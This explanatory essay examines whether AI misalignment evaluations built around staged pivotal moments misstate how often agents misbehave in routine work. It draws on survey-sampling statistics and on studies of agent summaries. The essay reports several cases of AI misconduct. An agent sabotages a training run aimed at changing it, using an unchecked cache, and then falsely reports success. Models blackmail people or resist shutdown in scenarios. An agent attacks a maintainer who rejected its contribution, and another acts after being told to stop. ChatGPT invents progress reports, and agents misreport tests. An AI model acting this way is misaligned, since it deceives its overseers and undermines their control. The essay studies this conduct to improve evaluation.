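# Whether evaluating AI judgment only at pivotal moments misrepresents ordinary behavior

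## Two questions an evaluation can answer

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run safety evaluations to find out whether an AI system will misbehave, for instance by deceiving the people it works for or sabotaging their projects. Many of these tests give the system one dramatic choice and record what it does. Most of a system's work is routine, and researchers disagree about how well these tests predict its behavior in that work.

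In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) staged one such choice at a fictional AI research project, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main research agent. According to planted files, the team planned to train away part of a model's capacity for introspection, the agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it, restricted its posting rights and queued the training run for 22:00. In one attempt, the agent noticed that the training job would load any file in a certain cache without checking it, and put a file full of zeros there. The job ran for three hours without making the intended change, and the agent reported success. It admitted the swap only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

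Lynch and colleagues put several of Anthropic's Claude models through the same scenario, and the ordinary use of those models is well documented. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, a person sends about four prompts, and the agent responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. About a quarter of the sessions are spent fixing something broken and another quarter writing something new. The rest mostly involve running software, planning, analysing data and drafting documents. Three such sessions would make a working day of perhaps 120 actions, and on most days nobody overrules the agent on an ethical question.

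Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the system an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. One complete attempt at a task by an agent is commonly called a run; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a "trial". A run leaves a transcript, the record of messages, actions, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning. A grader, either a person or another model, reads the transcript and labels it for the behavior in question. Lynch and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read each finished transcript and assign it to a category such as covert sabotage. In ordinary use, the natural units are the turn, a single response by the system, and the session, one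 whole conversation or stretch of work.

Judgment here means choosing among actions where the instructions leave discretion. When Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in its coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) and the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). So the agent exercises judgment throughout ordinary work, not only in a crisis, and mostly in small matters. It judges badly in routine work if it skips a test it ought to run or describes a half-finished fix as finished.

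A *pivotal moment* is a point in the system's work where its choice has unusually large consequences, or where misconduct is unusually tempting. The unguarded cache was pivotal for both reasons. A *routine stretch* is the run of ordinary steps between such points. Each step seems to matter little at the time, though a careless edit that looks harmless can cause serious problems a month later.

### What 20% means

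In a made-up example, an evaluator stages a crisis like Gemini's fifty times and the agent misbehaves in ten of them. The headline will be "misbehaved in 20% of trials", which answers a conditional question about what the agent does if this situation arises. A company about to release the agent to a million people also needs to know the frequency, meaning how often the agent misbehaves in use. Another thousand runs of the same crisis would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't help estimate that frequency.

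Among other things, the evaluator doesn't know how often the crisis comes up. If one session in a thousand contains something like it, the crisis accounts for two bad sessions in every 10,000, but if one in ten million does, it accounts for one bad session in 50 million. The test and the headline would be the same in both cases.

The evaluator also doesn't know what the agent does in sessions without a crisis. It might behave impeccably, or it might misreport its test results in one session out of fifty, in which case the overall rate of misbehavior is about 2% and the crises contribute little to it. A stress test can't establish that the agent misbehaves only under the kind of pressure the test applies, so its result isn't necessarily a worst case, although people sometimes treat it as one.

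Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI make nearly the same distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They write that pre-release evaluations generally serve two intertwined goals. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic. The other is to characterize its misbehaviors, including new ones, and how often each occurs after release. This second goal involves both finding misbehaviors and estimating their frequency, but a hard test may reveal a new kind of misconduct without indicating how common it is. Evaluations for both goals usually use prompts that someone picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI keeps such tests for the stress goal and proposes using ordinary traffic to forecast the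 frequency of all but the rarest misbehaviors.

Even the conditional answer applies only to one set-up, with its particular wording and the particular alternatives it rules out. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model and call the resulting rates a rough ballpark. They warn that they were deliberately searching for interesting failures, and that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models used to develop them.

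In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that the first versions of their tests typically produced no misconduct, so they tailored the tests until some appeared. They think this is acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail, but it makes the rate of misconduct hard to interpret. A model that interferes with its own shutdown in a tuned scenario may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or it may simply be easy to steer into any behavior with enough work on the prompt. To address this, they set twelve features of the scenario at random and independently of one another, such as whether the model faces replacement. They then run many of the combinations and use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes the rate. This gives a much better answer to the conditional question of how the model behaves in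 given circumstances, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### Why evaluators go to the pivotal moments

*Highlight sampling* means choosing cases because they are dramatic, difficult or consequential. The alternative, *representative sampling*, means choosing cases at random, so that each kind appears as often as it does in use. Despite everything above, people concerned with safety have strong reasons to prefer highlight sampling.

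Harm is concentrated in a small share of actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic and had Claude estimate how risky each was. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A random sample of a thousand calls would therefore include only about eight that look irreversible, yet a single error among the rare high-risk calls could have significant consequences. Anthropic had to score each call in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences, so the 0.8% figure wouldn't reflect damage that builds up through many small steps.

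Routine work also takes a long time to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts that run to hundreds of pages. In one case, an agent wrote a machine-learning paper from a research brief, delegating parts of the job to 79 sub-agents. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Reviewers who understand the subject are scarce, and their time can't increase as fast as the volume of text.

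Model graders read faster than people, but someone has to check them, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement among several model judges doesn't show that they are right. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling transcripts for closer review, reading some in full, and often looking at just a few turns, say five, on either side of a moment of interest. This is sensible, and looking only at those nearby turns is highlight sampling within a single transcript.

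Random samples can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every ten million conversations. An evaluator who randomly sampled one million conversations would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one such failure. A developer who relied on random samples alone would most likely release the model without seeing it. Staging the situation takes less effort and shows what the model does in it, provided somebody has thought of the situation.

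*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) argues that a model's values show in what it does when something tests them. A model can answer correctly that lying is wrong and still lie when honesty has a downside. If that is right, a thousand sessions in which honesty had no downside are weak evidence of honesty, however representative they are. This seems correct, but it supports testing models under the pressures users will actually apply at least as well as it supports inventing extreme ones.

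Finally, stress tests can warn of a risk before any real incidents are known. When Anthropic published its first experiments of this kind, in which models under threat of replacement resorted to blackmail, it knew of no such case in real use, and *Agentic misalignment* presents the work as a search for early evidence of future risks. At least one similar incident has since occurred. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident can't establish a rate, but it weakens the objection that such confrontations happen only in laboratories.

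### Base rates, reliability and safety claims

A *base rate* is how often a behavior occurs in a stated population of turns, sessions or runs. Someone who reads a highlight sample as representative is looking for a base rate, but the sample can't provide one because its striking cases weren't drawn from a stated population.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, find a precedent in the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and the story became famous. Her trainers had a large amount of signing to choose from and no estimate of how often two signs would fit by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace set out to document and count every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for, and the case for ape language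 collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. If a model resorts to blackmail in an elaborate story that blocks every harmless way out, the result shows that it can produce blackmail. They argue that the result reveals relatively little about the model's propensity to do so, or about how common the behavior would be in the world. Many of the experimenters would accept this. Summerfield and colleagues quote a team that studied a model that concealed insider trading and asked readers to treat the result as "an existence proof". People who cite such work tend to leave out this caution.

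The distinction between these two questions also gets lost in routine benchmarking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure. Some benchmark designers then present this proportion as a probability of unsafe behavior. Yu and colleagues would prefer that designers call it an "observed frequency" and weight each result by how common that kind of request is in real use.

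The same confusion affects assessments of reliability. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a codebase for an afternoon wants to know how consistently it does ordinary work well, and a staged crisis reveals little about that. A test suite made up only of crises could even lead developers to build an agent that treats odd requests as signs of a conspiracy. Lynch and colleagues observed something like this in a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote to the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop taking action. Anthropic's engineers advise testing cases where a behavior shouldn't occur as well as cases where it should.

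A claim about safety needs both answers. Yu and colleagues point out that safety engineers treat risk as a matter of both severity and likelihood. A staged crisis can show what an agent is capable of doing and how bad that would be, but anyone writing a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to find out from another source how likely the situation is. A developer with only crisis results might hold back a model over an event that would occur once in 50 million sessions, or release one that passed every crisis but misreports its tests every week. Someone with only a random sample of coding sessions would probably catch the misreported tests, but would not know what the agent does when it finds an unguarded cache and has a reason to use it.

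## How evaluators pick the moments

To test agents at pivotal moments, researchers have computed how much each decision matters, written situations in which misconduct would be tempting, and searched real conversations for signs that something went wrong. Any of these methods will usually turn up more of interest than reading transcripts at random, but each leaves something out, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

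### Computing which decisions matter

The most exact definition of an important moment comes from work on game-playing agents. These agents learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions, collect rewards and gradually learn to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to show people what such an agent can do without making them watch it for hours. They compare the result to the highlight videos that sports scouts use, except that they wanted to include failures as well as successes. They define the importance of a state (the situation the agent is in at a given step) as

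I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The maximum is the value of the best available action, and the minimum is the value of the worst. If the two are close, it hardly matters what the agent does. A self-driving car might have these (invented) values:

| State | Value of each action | I(s) |
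|---|---|---|
| Empty motorway | keep lane 100, change lane 99, slow down 97 | 3 |
| Approaching the right exit | take exit 100, drive past 60 | 40 |
| Pedestrian steps out | brake 90, swerve 50, keep going −400 | 490 |

The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent through many simulations and keeps a list of the most important states so far. Suppose the list has room for two. The motorway goes in first, then the exit. When the pedestrian appears, the program compares its score of 490 with the lowest score on the list, the motorway's 3, and replaces the motorway with the pedestrian. Even if the car spends 9,990 of every 10,000 steps on an empty motorway, the summary won't show any of them, because the formula doesn't include how often a state occurs.

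A viewer would learn little from a single frame, so the program also saves the steps around each important state. In the experiments, a summary had five 40-step clips, each including ten steps after the important state. The program chose the clips from 50 simulated games and left a gap between them so they wouldn't overlap.

If pedestrians step out often enough, those moments will fill the whole list. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar one on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one. A second pedestrian moment scoring 480 would then be compared with the first, which scored 490, so it would be left out and the exit would stay on the list.

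The formula uses the agent's own value estimates, which is a problem for safety testing. When a pedestrian steps out, a badly trained car might assign 91 to keeping going, 90 to braking and 88 to swerving. The importance of that state would then be only 3, so the summary would leave out the moment a viewer most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not identify the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

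The choice of formula also affects which moments count as important. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a version of Pac-Man with several redundant actions that always get low values. They measured importance as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. By that measure, the three states in the table score 1, 40 and 40, so missing an exit is as important as hitting a pedestrian.

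### What people learn from highlights

Highlights help people compare agents. Amir and Amir trained three agents on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. Some summaries used HIGHLIGHTS, some showed the agent's first five clips, and some showed five random clips, in which common situations come up most. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with highlights as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were three times as high with highlights as with random clips, and five times as high with the diverse variant.

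Later results were more mixed. Septon and colleagues asked people to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether a simulated driver put more weight on speed or on staying in the right-hand lane. Highlights helped participants more than randomly sampled clips did in Pac-Man (159 participants), but made no significant difference in the highway simulation (127 participants). Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway agents had too few ways to behave differently for the choice of clips to matter.

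Participants in these studies didn't have to estimate how often an agent fails, and highlights would have given them no basis for an estimate. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified a choice by citing one event they had seen, and recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is so that viewers don't give such events too much or too little weight. Participants' confidence was also a poor predictor of their accuracy, perhaps because they didn't know what the clips had left out.

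In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) came closer to testing whether selected moments misrepresent ordinary behavior. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it crossed very cautiously and often ran out of time. The third got such a large penalty for dying in the river that it never crossed the river. The researchers chose clips in eleven ways and analysed the answers of 77 people, each of whom saw clips chosen in six of those ways. Viewers rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

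Sequeira and Gervasio then compared these ratings with the agents' records over 2,000 games. Their measure runs from 0, if viewers judged the three agents' relative standing correctly, to 1, if they got it completely wrong.

| Clips shown | Error on reaching advanced levels | Error on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Only common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Only rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |

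Viewers who saw rare situations were good at judging which agents needed help but very bad at judging how far each could get. Common situations had the opposite effect. Only about 40 people saw each kind of summary, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is striking. A rare situation isn't necessarily an important one. Sequeira and Gervasio also tried clips of only the least favorable situations, which are closer to a stress test, and viewers underrated the best player.

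A summary with one clip of each of six kinds did poorly despite its variety, with an error of 0.52 on reaching advanced levels. Half of its clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure what to do, and the researchers think this made the players look worse than they were.

### Agents that differ only in routine play

Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that agents can act alike in the important states and still differ greatly in overall ability. For example, two cars that both brake for pedestrians may produce nearly identical highlights even if one drives badly the rest of the time.

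Amitai and Amir tested this with three Frogger agents that averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who watched highlights struggled to identify the better agent, even when one scored twice as much as the other. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which its frog jumped between logs.

Their alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, compares two agents in the same game. One agent plays, and at every step the program also computes what the other would have done. When their choices differ, the other agent plays on from that point for a few steps (five in Frogger). The program then compares the positions the two agents have reached, using both agents' estimates of how good each position is. The first agent continues its game, and later the agents swap roles. Viewers see the five disagreements that led to the largest gaps, with both agents on screen at once.

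Amitai and Amir randomly assigned 74 people to one of the two methods, and those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. In a second study, 45 people tried to identify the habits of simulated drivers. Showing disagreements worked better on one comparison but was not clearly better overall.

A developer replacing one model with another would want a comparison like this, because it can reveal differences in routine stretches that highlights miss. It shows only the largest differences, but the program has to log every disagreement to rank them, so it could easily report how often the agents disagree as well.

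Evaluators can also summarize whole games instead of picking moments from them. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 complete games by each agent into text and had a language model describe the agent's behavior. The descriptions included habits that would be hard to spot in any one clip, such as moving forward until blocked and then turning right. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text over highlight videos for understanding overall behavior, though it didn't make them significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent. Experts who checked the summaries gave them an average accuracy score of 0.82 out of 1, counting partial matches as half. At least one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls, didn't match anything the experts had seen.

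The importance formula is hard to apply to agents built on language models. Such an agent doesn't normally estimate a value for every action it could take. And at almost any step, a coding agent with enough access could do something ruinous, such as deleting the whole project, so the gap between its best and worst actions would nearly always be huge. Amir and Amir warn that their measure may not make sense where many actions are possible, since an agent will never consider the worst one. For language-model agents, evaluators mostly use their own judgment to decide what would be pivotal.

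### Writing a scenario

An evaluator who knows what kind of moment to look for can build it, as Lynch and colleagues did with the unguarded cache. In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 such scenarios based on the fraud triangle, a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can rationalise what they do. For an AI agent, they replaced pressure with a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of access to data. They combined each of five kinds of threat with each of seven industries and included an opportunity for misconduct in every scenario.

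In one scenario, an agent called ARGUS reviews claims at an insurance company. It learns that Dana Brooks, a senior adjuster, wants to shut it down because it has flagged too many legitimate claims as fraud. Brooks's own expense claims are in ARGUS's queue, and ARGUS could delay them with baseless fraud flags. In another, an office assistant learns that its trial will end on May 8 and that a particular administrator can extend it.

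The agent starts with two or three simple tasks and discovers the threat and the opportunity through its tools, for instance by reading email. When it has finished, it receives a message that its task queue is closed and gets one more chance to act. Zhang and colleagues ran each of ten models through every scenario 25 times, for 875 responses per model. GPT-5 mini judged the responses, and a human expert labelled 105 of them as a check. GPT-5 mini and the expert agreed substantially on misconduct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

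They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both, and measured the rate of misconduct again. These are the results in percent, with a simple average in the last row:

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
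| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 8.0 | 17.2 | 24.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of the full scenarios, but in only 0.3% without the planted threat and opportunity. This is strong evidence against reading the last column as a rate for ordinary work. This kind of misconduct should be rare in an office where nobody is trying to shut the agent down and it has no tempting opportunity to misbehave.

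Zhang and colleagues conclude that agentic misalignment "does not occur spontaneously", which goes further than their data. The judge looked only for the misconduct that each scenario was built to elicit, which in the office scenario was trying to influence someone to keep the agent running. An agent that never learns that an administrator can extend its trial has much less reason to try this, so some of the drop follows from the design. An agent that did its tasks badly and described them as done could still pass, because the tasks were trivially easy and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent completed them. The "Neither" column therefore gives little evidence about the misreported tests and half-finished fixes that matter in routine work.

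Even a 0.5% rate would be a lot in wide use, because it would mean 5,000 sessions in every million. That rate could be an overestimate, since the judge's mistakes often involved labeling neutral phrases as malicious.

The opportunity-only column is probably the most relevant to everyday use. Most agents seldom come across a plan to shut them down, but many often have opportunities for misconduct. An agent that writes its own progress reports, for example, can always make its work sound better than it was. With the threat removed and the opportunity kept, the average rate fell only from 24% to 17%, and it rose slightly for the two smallest GPT models. How often real work offers opportunities as tempting as those in the scenarios is an empirical question that writing more scenarios can't answer.

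The overall rate also depends on which scenarios the authors chose. The seven kinds of opportunity could be combined with the threats and industries in 245 ways, and the benchmark covers 35 of them, partly because some of the others would be unrealistic. Each of the 35 counts equally, however often it would come up in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate reached 84.6% for one kind of threat, so a benchmark with more scenarios of that kind would have given the model a worse score.

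### Searching for trouble in real conversations

Evaluators can start from situations that users have already run into instead of inventing them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for cases where the user's mood got worse, including only users whose settings allow this use of their data. The models then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

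Many of the problems were undramatic. One user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports. Another asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each of those questions would have been harmless on its own, and an evaluator looking for pivotal moments would have skipped them all.

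The great advantage of this method is that nobody has to imagine the failure beforehand. It also finds only things that actually happen, whereas an invented scenario may never occur. But it depends on the user reacting, and a reaction that only doubles the chance of a violation is a weak filter. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, the search flags 100 with two violations, and the other 900 contain nine more. The overall rate is 1.1%, so taking it to be 2% would overestimate it by 0.9 percentage points, and studying only the flagged conversations would miss about four-fifths of the violations.

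The violations the search misses probably also differ in kind from the ones it finds. Sheahan reports that the models caught some problems that users didn't seem to notice, but only in conversations where the mood had worsened. In one, a user wanted help rewriting a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search picked it up because the pleas in the message looked like signs of the user's own distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search would rarely find flattery that the user enjoys or a false report that the user believes.

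This blind spot is probably larger for coding agents, because people send them only a few prompts in a session and so have few chances to show their mood. If the agent says all the tests passed when it never ran them, the user may leave the session happy.

The models doing the search also make mistakes, though newer ones make fewer. Sheahan tested them on a mixture of real conversations and attempts by people to provoke bad behavior, in which problems were more common than in normal use. GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. A developer can reuse the cases a search finds to test later models, much as OpenAI does with Challenging Prompts, its set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The failure rate on such a set can't be used to estimate the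 rate in ordinary use unless someone knows how likely each conversation was to be included and weights the results accordingly.

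## The arithmetic of picking moments, and how to correct for it

An evaluator can sample pivotal moments much more heavily than routine ones and still estimate how often a system misbehaves overall. Survey statisticians worked out how to do this in the first half of the twentieth century. The first step is to divide the population into strata, which here means classes of turns that the evaluator samples separately. The overall rate of misconduct, R, is each stratum's share of all turns (W) times its rate of misconduct (p), added up over the strata:

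R = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Suppose an agent takes a million turns, with these invented figures:

| Stratum | Turns | Share | Rate of misconduct | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 5,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 500 |
| Routine | 995,000 | 99.5% | 0.05% | about 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |

Someone who tested only pivotal turns and took the result as the overall rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of a hundred. Yet if the developer made the agent behave perfectly in every pivotal turn, about half the incidents would still happen.

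The even split comes from the numbers chosen. If the routine rate were 0.005%, pivotal turns would account for 91% of incidents, and if it were 0.5%, they would account for 9%. So whether tests of pivotal moments cover most of an agent's misconduct depends on the routine rate, which those tests don't measure.

*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) discusses the same problem in connection with a survey of Polish workers. If workers make up 60% of the population in some districts and 5% in others, Neyman advised against leaving out the 5% districts as a rule, because they may contain just as many workers in total, and those workers' family conditions may be very different. Routine AI misconduct probably also differs in kind from misconduct at pivotal moments, with more misreported tests and less sabotage.

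### How the mix of cases changes a score

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, describe the gap between benchmarks and real use in similar terms. They define an agent's trustworthiness as an average over the scenarios it meets in deployment:

T(a) = E[m(a,s)], with s drawn from P_deploy

Here m(a,s) is how well agent a does in scenario s, and P_deploy is the probability distribution of scenarios in real use. A benchmark averages over a different distribution, P_bench, which omits many scenarios and includes few rare ones. In effect, it replaces the shares W with proportions its designers chose.

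The choice of moments can change which model looks safer. Qi and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 invented scenarios. In 26 of these, the agent had to carry out a legitimate request, and refusing counted as a failure. Another 22 tested whether the agent stayed within its permissions when someone offered a plausible excuse for exceeding them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B failed none of the first group and 20 of the second, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 3 and 14. If a company's work were an even mix of the two kinds, Qwen3-32B would fail 45% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 38%. If 95% of the work were legitimate requests, the failure rates would be 5% and 14%, and Qwen3-32B would be the better choice. These rates are rough because each group has so few scenarios, but the ranking can reverse without any change in either model's behavior.

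Qi and colleagues also rated each scenario's severity from 1 to 5. In a pilot with 24 scenarios, the smaller Qwen3-8B failed four, or 17%, and weighting by severity raised this to 21%. As Qi and colleagues point out, giving extra weight to high-consequence scenarios produces a risk-aware score. Neither figure estimates how often the model would fail in use, because that requires weighting each scenario in proportion to how often it occurs in deployment.

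### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose an evaluator reads one in five of the invented agent's pivotal turns and one in fifty of its routine turns. The sample then contains 1,000 pivotal turns, with about 100 incidents, and 19,900 routine turns, with about ten. Pooling them gives about 110 incidents in 20,900 turns, or 0.53%, which is about five times the true rate. If the evaluator had read half as many pivotal turns, the pooled figure would have been 0.29%, even though the agent's behavior was the same.

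*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of methods for finding sentences that express grievances, states that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity". The study uses three separate samples. A random sample of all sentences shows how common grievances are. A sample of sentences that scored high on a list of grievance words shows how often such sentences do express grievances, and a sample of low-scoring sentences shows what the list misses. OpenAI could check its search for worsening moods in the same way, by reading some of the conversations that the search did not select.

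To recover the overall rate from an uneven sample, the evaluator divides each observation by its probability of selection:

estimated R = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the turns sampled

N is the number of turns in the population, yᵢ is 1 if turn i contains misconduct and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that turn i is sampled. A pivotal turn with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, and a routine turn with a one-in-fifty chance counts fifty times. The 100 pivotal incidents then stand for 500, as do the ten routine incidents, so the estimate is 1,000 incidents in a million turns, or 0.1%.

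Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper, though *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, notes that Narain had proposed it a year earlier. A turn with misconduct has probability πᵢ of being sampled and adds 1/πᵢ to the sum if it is, so its expected contribution is exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right on average for any population, however uneven the sampling, as long as no πᵢ is zero.

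*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes two ways survey designs break that condition. One is undercoverage, as when a web survey can't reach households without internet access. The other is cut-off sampling, in which researchers deliberately exclude everyone above or below some threshold. A test suite of only pivotal moments uses cut-off sampling.

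Weighting cannot correct a sample that contains no routine turns. Suppose the evaluator reads every pivotal turn and finds 500 incidents. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.05%, if routine turns are faultless, to 99.55%, if every one of them contains misconduct, and the sample cannot narrow that range. Applying the formula anyway would give 0.05%, which assumes that the agent never misbehaves in routine work. Adding even a small random sample of routine turns removes the bias, although the estimate will be rough.

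Invented scenarios are harder to correct for because they weren't drawn from real use and have no probability of selection. An evaluator can use them to represent the pivotal stratum, taking p from the tests and W from real traffic. This is reasonable, but it assumes the agent misbehaves as often in staged moments as in real ones. If the staged moments were more tempting and the agent misbehaved in 20% of them instead of 10%, the estimated overall rate would be 0.15% instead of 0.1%.

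Matching the sample to the population by hand isn't a safe substitute for random selection. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep about 15% of the records from the 1921 census before officials destroyed the rest. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample would match Italy as a whole on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. Neyman reports that the sample's averages for those seven agreed well with the national figures, but other averages often didn't, and the spread of values matched even less well, including for some of the seven. A benchmark designer who matched the mix of topics in real conversations could still get the conversations' length or the users' patience wrong.

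### How to divide a sample

An evaluator who can afford to read only so many turns has to decide how many should be pivotal. The answer depends on how much each kind of incident matters. Let c be the harm done by one incident in a stratum, so that the quantity to estimate is the sum of cWp. If the evaluator reads n turns from a stratum, that stratum contributes

c²W²p(1−p)/n

to the variance of the estimate. Reading one more turn there reduces this by about c²W²p(1−p)/n². If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a turn from the second to the first improves the estimate. At the best division the reductions are equal, which means that n is proportional to cW√(p(1−p)), or in words:

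share × harm weight × √(rate × (1 − rate))

The last factor is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. It is zero if the agent always or never misbehaves, because one reading would then be enough, and it is largest when the rate is 50%. Statisticians call the result Neyman allocation, although Tchuprow had derived it in 1923, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. Neyman's original formula has no harm weight, but adding one doesn't change the derivation.

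For the invented agent, if all incidents count equally, the score is 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 for the pivotal stratum and 0.995 × 0.0224 = 0.0222 for the routine stratum. The sample should therefore be about 6% pivotal turns, twelve times their share of the population, and 94% routine turns. If a pivotal incident does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, the pivotal score rises to 0.15, and pivotal turns should make up about 87% of the sample.

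The choice matters a lot. The table shows three ways of reading 5,000 turns and the standard error of each estimate, as a percentage of the true value:

| Sample | Pivotal turns | Routine turns | Error in rate of incidents | Error in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 25 | about 4,975 | 45% | 62% |
| Best for the rate of incidents | 316 | 4,684 | 34% | 16% |
| Best for total harm | 4,354 | 646 | 88% | 2% |

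The sample that is best for estimating total harm is the worst of the three for estimating the rate of incidents, even with correct weights. It would include only 0.3 routine incidents on average, so it would usually include none. Even the second sample would include only two or three, and reducing the error in the rate to 10% would take more than 50,000 turns.

Some of the disagreement over highlight and representative sampling is therefore about what to estimate. Someone who thinks one act of sabotage is as bad as a hundred misreported tests has good reason to sample mostly pivotal turns, while someone who wants to know how often the agent can be trusted with ordinary work should sample mostly routine ones. The harm weight is a value judgment, so it can't be derived from statistics. But both people should sample from every stratum.

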